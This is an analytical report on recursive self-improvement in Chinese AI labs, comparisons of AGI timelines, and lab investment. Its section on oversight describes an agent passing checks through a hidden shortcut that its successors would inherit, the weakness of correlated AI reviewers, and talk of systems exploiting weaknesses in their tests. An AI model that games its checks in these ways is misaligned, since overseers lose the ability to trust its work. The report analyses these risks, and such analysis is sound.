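
An improvement counts as recursive self-improvement only if it lasts beyond a single task and successor systems inherit it. Correcting a mistake in a chatbot's answer doesn't qualify, because the next conversation starts from the same model. The correction might qualify if the model also turned the mistake into a training exercise for its successor.

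*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) applies the five levels to an AI that writes packages of skills for robots and other embodied agents. Each new session inherits the package and the evidence from earlier versions, so the package can keep improving. But the AI's own parameters, instructions, tools and way of diagnosing faults stay the same. The researchers claim that their system carries out improvements, chooses strategies and acquires experience, but not that it improves the AI making those improvements.

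This limitation is common. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveys the field and concludes that hardly any system changes its own procedure for making improvements, so "nothing improves the loop". A Level 5 system would have to change that procedure too, and keep only the changes that lead to better improvements later. Testing such changes is slow because a lab has to run several rounds of improvement with each version of the procedure to tell which is better.

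Duan and colleagues expect progress to vary by field, with a relatively clear path in software engineering and a harder one in robotics and scientific discovery. The main reason is probably that a computer can easily check most software. *MetaRSI* found that 69% of 45 self-improving systems worked towards a target that a machine can check, such as a set of software tests or a multiple-choice answer. It attributes the pattern to how results are verified, not to the field. On that view, a robot that sorts parts into marked boxes might improve itself sooner than a program that designs attractive web pages.

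In AI research, a computer can easily check whether a new program trains a model faster, but not whether a research question is worth six months of a lab's chips. A system that had automated all the work that computers can easily check might therefore still need people to choose which questions to pursue.

The road map's safeguards include verified test environments in which developers can confirm that each update is safe and beneficial before they deploy it. Duan and colleagues also want a reliable way to tell whether a system is becoming more capable or just exploiting weaknesses in its tests.

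A system's score can even rise without cheating and without the system being able to do anything new. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) showed this with a simple program-repair tool that contained no neural network. The tool had to change the logical operations in a small program until its output matched a hidden target. It needed 1,094 attempts on average, but only about 10 when a checker showed it an input that each failed attempt got wrong. With enough attempts, the tool could solve the same 2,187 problems with or without this help. Letting the tool edit the whole program instead of only part of it raised the number of solvable problems from 81 to 2,187. On a benchmark that limits the number of attempts, either change could raise the score, but only the permission to edit the whole program would let the tool solve problems it couldn't have solved before.

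Duan and colleagues give no timetable for reaching any of the levels. Kayla Blomquist of the University of Oxford told Live Science that the paper isn't a practical road map, though it could help developers and policymakers understand the difficulties and risks. She also doubts there will be an obvious "last" model built by humans, because the paper describes a gradual handover. Her objection is a good one, since no particular model would mark the end of human development if people's share of the work fell from 40% to 30% and then to 20%.

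Peter Bentley of University College London is much more dismissive. He told Live Science that it is "nonsense" to think AI will start producing better and better AIs by itself, and that a system can't recursively improve unless it can also improve its training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. He is right that computers have improved themselves by trial and error for decades without an intelligence explosion. But the hardware requirement seems too strong, because a lab can often make a model better or faster on the chips it already has. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement more broadly, as a process that can include people, many agents and ordinary data centres, as long as the improvements from one cycle help produce further ones.

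### What Zhipu's agent did

Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, gave the most specific example from a Chinese company of AI working on its own development on 17 September 2026. He said that Zhipu had fully deployed its GLM-5.3-Flash model on Chinese-made AI chips within two weeks. An "Infra Agent" driven by GLM-5.3 did most of the work. Yicai reports that throughput, the amount of work the system does in a given time, "rose 3.2 times" (提升3.2倍), which can mean that it rose to either 3.2 or 4.2 times its earlier level.

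Adapting a model to another maker's chips is difficult, and it is especially useful to a company that can't buy enough Nvidia chips. Software written for one maker's chips often runs slowly on another's, or not at all. Engineers must rewrite the parts that do the heaviest calculations, find where the chip is waiting for data, and repeat this until the whole model runs quickly.

Tang said the real breakthrough was the layered verification interfaces (分层验证接口) that his team had built for the agent, rather than the speed. Yicai's short report doesn't include his description of the layers, but one might check that a rewritten calculation runs, a second that it gives the same numbers as the original, a third that it is faster, and a fourth that the whole model still answers questions well. An agent with such checks can try hundreds of changes without asking an engineer about each one.

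The agent did most of the deployment, but Zhipu's team built the means of judging it, and presumably also chose the model, the chips and the goal. "Most" could mean 60% of the work or 95%, and the rest may have included the problems that the agent couldn't solve. It is also hard to tell how impressive the throughput gain was without a starting point. Early versions of software on an unfamiliar chip are usually slow, so tripling the throughput of the first working version would be much easier than tripling that of software that experts had already tuned.

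The agent that made GLM-5.3-Flash faster to run searched for a faster program within checks designed by engineers, so it is probably at level 1 or 2 on Duan's scale. It did not make the model more intelligent.

Tang thinks the work can nevertheless lead to better models. He describes a loop in which "the model optimises the system and the system serves the model" (模型优化系统、系统服务模型). One way this could work is by saving time, because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate a great many answers. If generating them took half of the training time and became 3.2 times faster, training would take 0.5 + 0.5/3.2 ≈ 0.66 of its previous time. That would be a useful saving, but training would be much less than three times as fast because the other half would take as long as before.

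The other way seems more important. Tang says that each task the agent completes can be used to train its successors, since it comes with real infrastructure and a reliable check. In January he had complained that tasks a machine can check were running out. If Zhipu can turn its own engineering work into such tasks, it will have more of them, though mainly in computer engineering. There is no obvious reason that practice at speeding up chips would make a model better at law or teaching.

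This would also partly replace the continual learning that Liang Wenfeng considers essential. If Zhipu can train each new model on the work of the one before, GLM-5.3 doesn't have to learn permanently from its two weeks of work. But that wouldn't help Liang's imaginary office worker, who needs to remember what somebody told him the day before.

Yao Shunyu of Tencent asked in January what a self-learning model would have to do to convince people. Zhipu could offer good evidence by training two otherwise similar models, only one of them on the agent's completed tasks, and having each handle deployment on an unfamiliar chip. If the model trained on those tasks finished sooner and with less help from engineers, the agent's work would be making later models better at AI development. If the two did equally well, the agent would have saved Zhipu's staff some work but not started recursive improvement.

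On 13 September, Zhipu said it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds from a US$5 billion fundraising, or just under $3 billion, on its next generation of GLM models and a "fully self-training system", according to CNA. That sum covers both, so it could include very little spending on self-training beyond what Zhipu would have spent on a new model anyway. "Fully" describes an aim, since Tang said four days later that complete RSI was still far off.

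### MiniMax and the university experiments

Earlier in 2026, MiniMax described a different form of self-improvement in "Early Echoes of Self-Evolution", an article on its M2.7 model. CNA reports that M2.7 could update its memory and build complex skills while it ran reinforcement-learning experiments, and that this experience fed back into its learning. For example, a model that records which experiments failed won't use computing time to repeat them.

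This sounds closer to level 3 than Zhipu's example does, because the model accumulates experience as it works. But giving a model a written memory is easier than changing the model itself, and notes can help it avoid past mistakes without making it more capable. M2.7's notes would help MiniMax most if they led to changes in how the company trained the next model, which could then keep better notes. Xue, the company's vice-president, expects each model to help build a better one, but CNA gives no figure for how much M2.7 contributed.

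Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have published a system, ASI-Evolve, that proposes changes to a model's data, structure or training method, runs experiments, analyses the results and uses them to choose the next change. According to New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking*, it found a change to the attention mechanism that raised the score on a standard test by 0.97 points, compared with 0.34 for an improvement designed by humans. That gain is nearly three times as large, on one test of one component. New Atlas calls it "nearly three times faster", but the figures don't measure how long either improvement took.

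The system also had considerable human help. It starts each round with knowledge that people have accumulated about the problem. Xu Weixian, one of the researchers, said that people always supply an experiment's purpose and core ideas, and that the system is valuable for exploring quickly in the direction they set.

Live Science describes another experiment, A-Evolve-Training, in which an AI tried to improve an LLM with 30 billion parameters over four rounds. The AI used the results of each round to adjust its approach in the next, and the LLM's benchmark performance rose modestly.

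A loop can run for several rounds and still add little in total. If the first round makes a lab's research 10 percentage points faster, and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, which never exceeds 20. More generally, if the first gain is g and each gain is r times the previous one, the total approaches g/(1 − r) when r is less than 1. If r is 1, every round adds the same amount. The gains produce something like Good's explosion only if r is greater than 1.

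Four rounds are too few to estimate r with any confidence. Alibaba says Qwen3.8-Max has completed 33 rounds. If it published the gain from each round, along with the computing power and human work each one took, researchers could estimate r much better. Even then, r might change once the system had made the easy improvements.

### Tang on limits and oversight

Tang's position is more moderate than the phrase "fully self-training system" suggests. In September he said that a small loop was running but that full recursive self-improvement (RSI) was far away. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that by 2 November he was calling RSI a critical path to AGI. He argued that AI able to improve its own development could transform research but would also create new risks for human oversight.

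These statements are consistent with each other and with Tang's earlier view that models lack memory and continual learning, if he now expects AI to help researchers work out how to add them. He still treats control as part of the problem, as he did when he included superalignment in Zhipu's research.

Zhipu's own loop shows why oversight could become harder. An agent might speed up a model by skipping a calculation that matters only in very long documents. If none of the checks included such a document, engineers would unknowingly deploy a slightly worse model. If they also turned the task into training material, the model's successor would learn that the shortcut was the right answer. The mistake would spread the same way improvements are supposed to, and the engineers would have less reason to look for it as the agent's record improved.

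Using more AI reviewers would help only if they made different mistakes. Lu considers a check that gives the right verdict at least two-thirds of the time on every case. If N such checks are independent and the majority decides, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most e^(−N/18), or about 0.4% for 101 checks. But Lu points out that this bound doesn't apply to correlated judges. The verdicts of 101 copies of GLM-5.3 would be highly correlated, so if one copy overlooked the missing calculation, most of the others probably would too. People, or at least models with a different training history, would still need to do some of the checking.

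Stricter checking would also slow the loop. A company that tested every change on long documents, rare languages and possible misuse would make fewer changes per week than a rival that tested only for speed. A company in a hurry will therefore be tempted to check less, even though checking is what lets Zhipu's agent work without constant supervision.

### Can these claims be compared with American ones?

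American companies report larger numbers. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration*, also in September, that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

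It is tempting to conclude that Claude does a quarter of Anthropic's research while Zhipu's agent is still setting up chips. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy did say, in the South China Morning Post report that CNA republished, that American companies appeared to be several months ahead, and he may well be right. But the claims about self-improvement can't show this, because each of them measures something different:

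| Claim | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026: 26% | Research and development work that Claude "leads" under human supervision | How much the supervisors had to correct |
| Anthropic, June 2026: 80% | Code that Claude wrote | Who decided what the code should do |
| OpenAI, September 2026: "research intern" | Ability to do tasks of a certain kind and length | How much of OpenAI's research consists of such tasks |
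| Zhipu, September 2026: "most" of the work | One deployment on Chinese chips | The rest of Zhipu's research |
| MiniMax, 2026: M2.7's "self-evolution" | Things the model could do during experiments | How often it did them, and how much they helped |
| ASI-Evolve, 2026: 0.97 points | The gain on one test | The human ideas that guided the search |

Estimates of how much AI development is automated depend heavily on what is measured. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May but led only 26% of its research and development in August. If Zhipu counted code and Anthropic counted leadership, Zhipu could report a number three times as high with the same degree of automation. A lab whose agents wrote nearly all the code for experiments designed by people could truthfully report 90% if it counted code, or zero if it counted who designed the experiments.

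The companies also grade themselves. Anthropic acknowledges using its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. Those models may define leading a project too loosely, and if Anthropic changed the rating model between February and August, that could explain some of the increase. Zhipu's "most" comes from its founder, who was describing his company's product days after it announced a large fundraising. OpenAI's threshold is easier to understand, but its agents didn't always succeed alone. Help Net Security reported that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

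Even an accurate percentage wouldn't show that improvement had become recursive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that AI's growing part in research doesn't by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement. AI could do 80% of the work on every new model for ten years while each model improved on the last by the same amount, or by less. Willison's short definition of RSI, "when AI systems help train their successors", would include that case, and would include Zhipu once it trains a model on its agent's completed tasks. Under the stricter definition, the help has to make the next round of improvement more effective.

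A fair comparison would give each lab's agent the same research problems, chips and time, have outsiders judge the results, and record every hour of human help. Testing for recursion would take longer, because each lab would have to repeat the comparison with its next model and report how much human work and computing power it took to build that model. Chinese labs might do relatively well even if their agents were weaker, since they have had more practice at getting results from few chips. They might also do worse than their announcements suggest, because a deployment with clear checks is one of the easiest parts of AI development to hand over to an agent.

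## When do they expect AGI, and how do their dates compare with Western forecasts?

Few leaders of Chinese AI labs name a year for AGI. Chinese forecasters have named years between 2026 and the 2040s, but for very different things, from human-level intelligence to the end of most office jobs. Several American lab leaders expect AGI, superintelligence or automated AI research by about 2030, while the experts whom Western researchers survey tend to say about 2050. Western forecasts therefore differ from each other at least as much as Chinese labs' forecasts differ from American labs'.

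### The Chinese dates

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek gave the widest range. When a journalist asked him in July 2024 how long AGI would take, he said it "could be two, five, or ten years" (2026, 2029 or 2034) and would in any case happen "in our lifetimes", in ChinaTalk's translation. He gave no probabilities and didn't say in that answer what he would count as AGI.

Robin Li of Baidu had been more pessimistic two months earlier. At the VivaTech fair where he said nobody knew how to reach AGI, he also said it was more than ten years away, according to CNBC. Li's earliest date is therefore about the same as Liang's latest.

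In May 2026, investors asked Liang for a date three times, according to the leaked transcript published by Gelonghui. Two asked when continual learning would be solved, and he gave no year. Someone then asked in the meeting's chat how long AGI would take and whether Chinese hardware could catch up by then. Liang talked about Chinese models and chips, but of AGI he said only that it would at least have to keep learning.

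Liang readily gave dates for other things. He expected Chinese models to match foreign ones within a year or two, and Chinese developers to have good enough training data within about a year. He thought people would see within a year that the software for Chinese chips worked. He said DeepSeek might start training a model with 150 billion active parameters (those used for each token) at the end of 2026 if all went well. He expected a shortage of chip production to last through 2028 but probably not for five years. Other companies have already solved most of these problems, so Liang can estimate how long DeepSeek or its suppliers will need, but he has no similar precedent for continual learning.

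At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, spoke about jobs rather than AGI. He said AI could threaten jobs in five to ten years, once it is good enough to take over some human work (RTHK, 2025). He also said it could take over "the rest of work" in 10 to 20 years, or between 2035 and 2045 (The Daily Star, *AI could replace human jobs in 10-20 years, warns DeepSeek researcher*).

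He may have meant only knowledge work. AI Proem's *China’s AI ‘Six Dragons’ Mapped Out Ambitions and Caution in Wuzhen*, compiled from Chinese media, reports him as saying that AI could replace the vast majority of knowledge workers' jobs over that period. That would exclude plumbers and nurses, whom "the rest of work" seems to include. An AI without a body could do knowledge work, but physical jobs would also require capable robots in enormous numbers. Either kind of replacement could come well after AGI, because employers take time to replace staff.

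Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, was asked about superintelligence when the company released GLM-4.6 on 30 September 2025, and said the concept was too vague for a specific timeline, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China’s Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030* (2025). He thought some form of it might exist by 2030 but would probably surpass people only in some respects. That is a safe forecast, because computers had already surpassed people at Go and a good deal of mathematics.

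Yang Yanqing of ShanghaiTech University and the AI observer An Xu set a much higher bar for superintelligence in Yicai Global's *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* (2026). They say it must consistently outperform organisations of tens of thousands of top experts in almost every field. One test they suggest is whether a system could work out the axioms of a science from early physical observations, without reading any human science. The partial superintelligence Zhang predicts for 2030 could fail that test completely.

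Two other Chinese forecasts concern AGI more directly, though neither is precise. The paper from AIR, the Tsinghua institute that Zhang Yaqin heads, puts true AGI perhaps ten or even twenty years away. Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, said in Wuzhen that he expected meaningful progress in robot intelligence within two years, according to AI Proem. He also said that solving the general model for robotics would amount to achieving AGI. His two-year forecast is for progress towards such a model, not its completion, so it isn't a prediction of AGI by 2027.

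Tang Jie of Zhipu, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Eddie Wu of Alibaba have named AGI or superintelligence as a goal without giving a year. Chan observes that Chinese technology leaders don't give the "shockingly fast timelines" of their American counterparts. That fairly describes what most of them say now, although Liang's "two years" was as short as almost any timeline an American lab leader gave in 2024.

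### The Western dates

American lab leaders often give dates for automating AI research because they hope the remaining advances toward AGI will follow from it. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI building its successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. Clark's milestone is harder to reach because OpenAI's automated researcher could still work with humans.

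Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that AI systems could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks in 2027 if the present trend continues. The trend comes from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks an AI can complete half the time, based on how long skilled people need for them. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours. Two working weeks, or 80 hours, would take about 2.3 more doublings. Anthropic thinks the length doubles roughly every four months, so an AI would reach 80 hours around the start of 2027. At the seven months per doubling that METR found over 2019–2025, it would do so in the summer of 2027.

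The forecast therefore assumes that the trend will continue, but isn't very sensitive to its exact pace. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. An AI that finishes a two-week task half the time is still far from replacing the person who does it. METR's tasks mostly involve software, where instructions are clear and a computer can check much of the result. An AI might meet Anthropic's forecast and still need to be told who Xiao Wang is in Liang's example.

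Other leaders of American companies have made forecasts about AGI, superintelligence or jobs. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, estimated in April 2026 that AGI would arrive around 2030, according to Toby's Guide's *Demis Hassabis* (2026). He resigned from Google in August. Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted in September 2025 that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. Chan quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, who said in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months.

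Forecasters who don't run labs give a wider spread of dates. On 26 July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second requires more, including a robot that can assemble a model car. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) describes a single detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, so its dates aren't medians. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that METR's task length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, close to Anthropic's estimate.

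The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The paper defines AGI as a system that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If it did arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) expected it in 2047.

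News reports are likely to drop the condition, which makes 2050 sound more definite than it is. If there is an 80% chance of AGI this century, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%, so the unconditional median would be later than 2050. The 40% figure is approximate because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median year.

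| Group | Speaker or survey | Date named | What would arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies and institutes | Robin Li, May 2024 | After 2034 | AI as smart as a human in every respect |
| | Liang Wenfeng, July 2024 | 2026, 2029 or 2034 | AGI, undefined in that answer |
| | Zhang Peng, September 2025 | By 2030 | AI that surpasses people in some respects |
| | Chen Deli, November 2025 | 2035–2045 | AI that replaces most knowledge workers, or takes over the rest of work |
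| | Wang Xingxing, November 2025 | By late 2027 | Meaningful progress in robot intelligence |
| | AIR at Tsinghua | In 10 or even 20 years | "True" AGI |
| | Liang Wenfeng, May 2026 | No date given | AI that can at least keep learning |
| | Tang Jie, Yang Zhilin, Eddie Wu | No date given | AGI or superintelligence |
| American and British lab leaders | Sam Altman, September 2025 | By 2030 | Superintelligence |
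| | Mustafa Suleyman, February 2026 | February–August 2027 | Automation of most white-collar work |
| | Demis Hassabis, April 2026 | Around 2030 | AGI |
| | Jack Clark, May 2026 | End of 2028, roughly 60% | AI that builds its successor without people |
| | Anthropic, June 2026 | 2027, if the trend holds | AI capable of tasks that take a person weeks |
| | OpenAI, September 2026 | March 2028 (target) | An automated AI researcher |
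| Forecasters | Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028; October 2032 | Weakly general AI; the first general AI system |
| | Superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 | AI better than top professionals in every non-physical job |
| Surveyed experts | Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | The same |

### How much of the gap is a gap in definition?

A newspaper could report that OpenAI expects its breakthrough in 2028 while a DeepSeek researcher expects his between 2035 and 2045. The gap would appear to be between 7 and 17 years. But the two statements describe different achievements, which belong on different rungs of a ladder:

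| Rung | Statement | Date | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI automates AI research | OpenAI's target | March 2028 | Skill in one occupation, most of it done on computers |
| 2. AI outperforms most professionals | Forecasting Research Institute's expert median, if before 2100 | 2050 | Skill in every non-physical occupation, including those where nobody can easily check the result |
| 3. AI replaces most jobs | Chen Deli | 2035–2045 | Employers, customers and regulators who accept it, and robots if manual work counts |

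Chen's date for the third rung is earlier than the surveyed experts' date for the second. He may be more optimistic about the technology than they are, but the third rung is also easier in one way, because an AI could replace an average accountant without being better than 90% of accountants. A cheap, adequate system might take over most office jobs while the best lawyers and doctors still outperformed it.

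Changing the definition of AGI moves the Metaculus forecast by about four years, from August 2028 to October 2032. The midpoint of Chen's range is about 12 years after OpenAI's target, so a four-year shift would explain about a third of the difference. In surveys of AI researchers, described below, a change of wording moves the median by about 70 years, several times the whole difference. Neither pair of definitions exactly matches the first and third rungs, but the Metaculus-based estimate is probably too low because the third rung depends on how fast companies and governments change, which neither Metaculus definition requires.

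The other way is to compare Chinese and American statements about roughly the same thing. If Chen meant knowledge workers, his second forecast covers nearly the same thing as Suleyman's, but their dates are still 8 to 18 years apart. They do disagree, though perhaps as much about how quickly companies can reorganise as about what AI will be able to do. Chen's first forecast, of job losses by 2030 to 2035, is closer to Amodei's forecast of 2026 to 2030 for entry-level work.

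The size of the gap between the countries therefore depends heavily on which American forecast is used for comparison. Chen sounds extremely cautious next to Suleyman, but rather bold next to the median American or European expert.

### Why do Chinese leaders give so few dates?

Zhang's reason was that superintelligence is too vague a concept to put a date on. This is a fair objection, but forecasters can address it by choosing a definition, as the Forecasting Research Institute did. Zhang effectively did the same when he distinguished AI that surpasses people in some respects from full superintelligence.

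When an investor asked whether AGI would have a critical point, Liang said it would not, although progress might become non-linear as AI speeds up AI research, according to The Low Down's translation. In the Chinese transcript he also says that the "singularity", at which models develop their own successors, would be a long and gradual process. If so, any single year for AGI is somewhat arbitrary, but it could still be useful as an estimate of when gradual progress will probably reach a chosen level.

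Yang and An report that researchers see little scientific value in predicting exactly when a technological singularity will occur. They recommend working on safety evaluation and forecasting computing power instead. This is a good argument against predicting precise dates but a weaker one against estimating rough probabilities. A government should prepare differently if it thinks human-level AI has a 30% chance of arriving within three years than if it thinks the chance is 1%.

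The best reason for not giving a date is that nobody knows how to make continual learning work, and it is hard to predict when somebody will figure it out. But Hassabis also named continual learning as an unsolved problem, along with long-term reasoning and memory, and still estimated 2030 for AGI. His list is very similar to Liang's and Tang's. Chinese and Western researchers can therefore agree about what present models lack, while only some of them are willing to guess when they will find it.

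Commercial incentives probably explain part of the difference. An early date helps a company that needs investors to pay for huge data centres before revenue justifies them. Yet Liang was talking to investors, and they pressed him hard to name a year. A date would have helped him, so he most likely gave none because he didn't have one he believed. ChinaTalk notes that Liang doesn't sound as if he is racing against time, and that a company that is behind has an interest in hoping the race is far from over.

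Chinese lab leaders also have no official AGI date to support or contradict. Chan points out that government documents give timelines for adopting AI but not for an explosive takeoff. An executive who promised AGI by 2028 would therefore be making a prediction that no government plan requires, and could be embarrassed in two years if it proved wrong.

### Did Asian researchers once expect AGI sooner?

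*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018) reports a 2016 survey that found almost the opposite of today's contrast between Chinese and American lab leaders. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted all 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS and ICML in 2015, the two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied.

Grace and colleagues asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents were given a probability and asked for the year by which they thought it would be reached, while others were given a year and asked for the probability. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2061, 45 years after the survey.

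Respondents from Asia put the probability at 50% after 30 years, in 2046, and those from North America after 74 years, in 2090. The difference was slightly larger between China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, whose forecasts reached 50% after 28 and 76 years respectively.

These figures don't describe researchers working in China. Grace and colleagues grouped respondents by where they took their undergraduate degree, and many of those counted as Asian were by then studying or working elsewhere. Only about a fifth of the researchers replied, and dividing 352 people by region leaves small groups. The sample also excludes everyone who didn't publish at those two conferences, including many of the engineers who built products for Chinese internet companies.

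The wording of the question made a bigger difference than the region. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The median for occupations was 122 years away, 77 years later than for tasks. The two answers should be close, since an occupation consists of tasks. Perhaps the word "occupation" made people picture a robot surgeon or a machine running a school. Because the answers depend so much on wording, the 44-year gap between regions is less impressive.

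The same research group has since repeated the survey with more people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports median forecasts of 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations from 2,778 researchers who had published at six venues. These headline medians combine every region, so they don't show whether the gap between Asia and North America has lasted. The median for all tasks is now almost the same as the Asian respondents' median in 2016, so researchers as a whole have moved towards their view, though this doesn't show that the view was right.

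The old survey also doesn't show that the order of Chinese and American forecasts has since reversed. It asked researchers, while the early American dates of recent years come from people who run companies. It is quite possible that a typical researcher at Alibaba expects AGI sooner than a typical researcher at an American university, even though Suleyman expects it sooner than either. Finding out would require a survey that uses the same definition of AGI for people in similar jobs in both countries.

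### How have their forecasts done so far?

The researchers surveyed in 2016 underestimated how quickly language models would improve. They expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, but chatbots could do it within about a year of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is also substantially underestimating progress. The experts' median of 2050 may therefore be too late, although an error about essays is only weak evidence of an error about every profession.

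The earliest of Liang's three dates has also passed. Two years after his 2024 interview, DeepSeek did not have AGI by his own standard, because its models couldn't keep learning. This hardly counts against him, since he also mentioned five and ten years. But without probabilities his range is hard to check, because he will have been right if AGI arrives at almost any time before 2035.

Liang's forecast about the software for Chinese chips looks better. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 the delivery company Meituan launched LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and revealed that it had trained the model entirely on Chinese-made chips. The analyst Paul Triolo told the magazine that this would have been inconceivable in October 2022, when the American export controls began. One successful training run shows that a company can train a very large model without Nvidia, though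 not that the software for Chinese chips is as convenient as Nvidia's.

In January, Tang Jie forecast a fundamentally new paradigm, one of his two predictions about 2026. By November he was describing recursive self-improvement as a critical path to AGI, which suggests that the field had not yet reached AGI. He could claim that self-improvement is the new paradigm, but Zhipu's "small loop" arranges familiar methods in a new way, and in January he seemed to be predicting more than that.

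Tang's other prediction was about when China would catch up. In June 2026, an X user asked when China might produce a rival to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's flagship model. Elon Musk said "probably" the first quarter of 2027, and Tang replied that it "won't take that long". Shen, who reported the exchange for the South China Morning Post, took this to mean before the end of 2026, which is the natural reading.

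Zhipu had a commercial reason to sound confident. It had just released GLM-5.2, days after American officials briefly disrupted access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models for some users abroad and for foreign nationals. Customers who had lost access to the best American models, or feared losing it, were likely to be interested in a company that promised an equivalent within months.

In later accounts, Zhipu had a different model to match. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* says Tang promised a model matching Mythos by the end of the year. Claude Mythos Preview came out before Fable 5, which Shen describes as the most advanced model in the world at the time of the exchange. Mythos Preview should therefore be the easier target, at least in general ability, and Tang might be right about only one of the two models.

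By September, Zhipu had come close to Mythos Preview on a test by Anthropic's own red team, which Willison quotes. Models tried to take full control of a program by exploiting flaws in it. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of its attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2, Zhipu's newest model when Tang made his prediction, never succeeded. The test used 100 tasks. If each model tried each task once, GLM-5.3 succeeded four times and Mythos Preview six, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much more often than not. The difference would be more meaningful if the models made more attempts. The test also covers only one skill, and a model could be nearly as good as Mythos at breaking into software but much worse at other work.

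Zhipu was further behind on general ability. Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one index, gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 53 in early September. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reports scores of 45 for GLM-5.3 and 44 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 later that month. Fable 5.1 improves on Fable 5, the model Tang was asked about, so the gap to Fable 5 may have been smaller. In July, ChinaTalk had said Kimi K3 showed that Chinese labs were "certainly getting close".

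Tang's reply, read naturally, gives his prediction until 31 December 2026 to come true. For that to happen, a Chinese lab would probably need to release another model that improves on its predecessor as much as GLM-5.3 did on GLM-5.2. Even then, it would only match the best American models of June. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and by the end of that month it scored 58 on the same index.

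## Do their investments and conduct match what they say?

The labs' investments and conduct only partly match what they say. A lab that expected AGI soon would presumably gather its chips in a few large clusters, put research before revenue, compete hard for researchers and prepare for the dangers. Since early 2025 Chinese companies have moved closer to this in computing power, but much less in safety. Their spending also doesn't reliably show what they believe. Tencent, whose clearest statement about AGI is one scientist's personal goal, has recently spent more than Alibaba, which says it is pursuing superintelligence.

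### What Chinese and American companies spend

In the speech that set out his route to superintelligence, Eddie Wu said Alibaba was spending 380 billion yuan on AI infrastructure over three years and would increase that amount. According to TechNode, he also planned for Alibaba's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. That is growth of about 26% a year, and part of it had already happened when he spoke. More efficient chips would make Alibaba's computing power grow faster than its energy use, but probably much more slowly than the tenfold yearly growth that Li Guangmi attributed to the leading model companies.

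Alibaba has since spent faster than it planned. Its capital spending was 67.8 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026 and 50.5 billion in the third, according to 饶 (2026), *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* ("Cloud profits double, ten billion yuan goes into Qwen"). This six-month total equals 31% of the three-year sum, although capital spending covers more than AI and Alibaba attributes part of the rise to more expensive components.

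Tencent spent 134 billion yuan in the same six months, compared with Alibaba's 118 billion. Tencent spent 81.4 billion of that in the third quarter, more than in all of 2025 (The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*). ByteDance was considering spending up to $70 billion in 2026, more than double its 2025 total (The Straits Times' *ByteDance gets $37.6b loan, Asia’s second-largest in 2026* (2026)).

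American companies spend far more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend a combined $720–740 billion in 2026 and spent over $210 billion in the third quarter.

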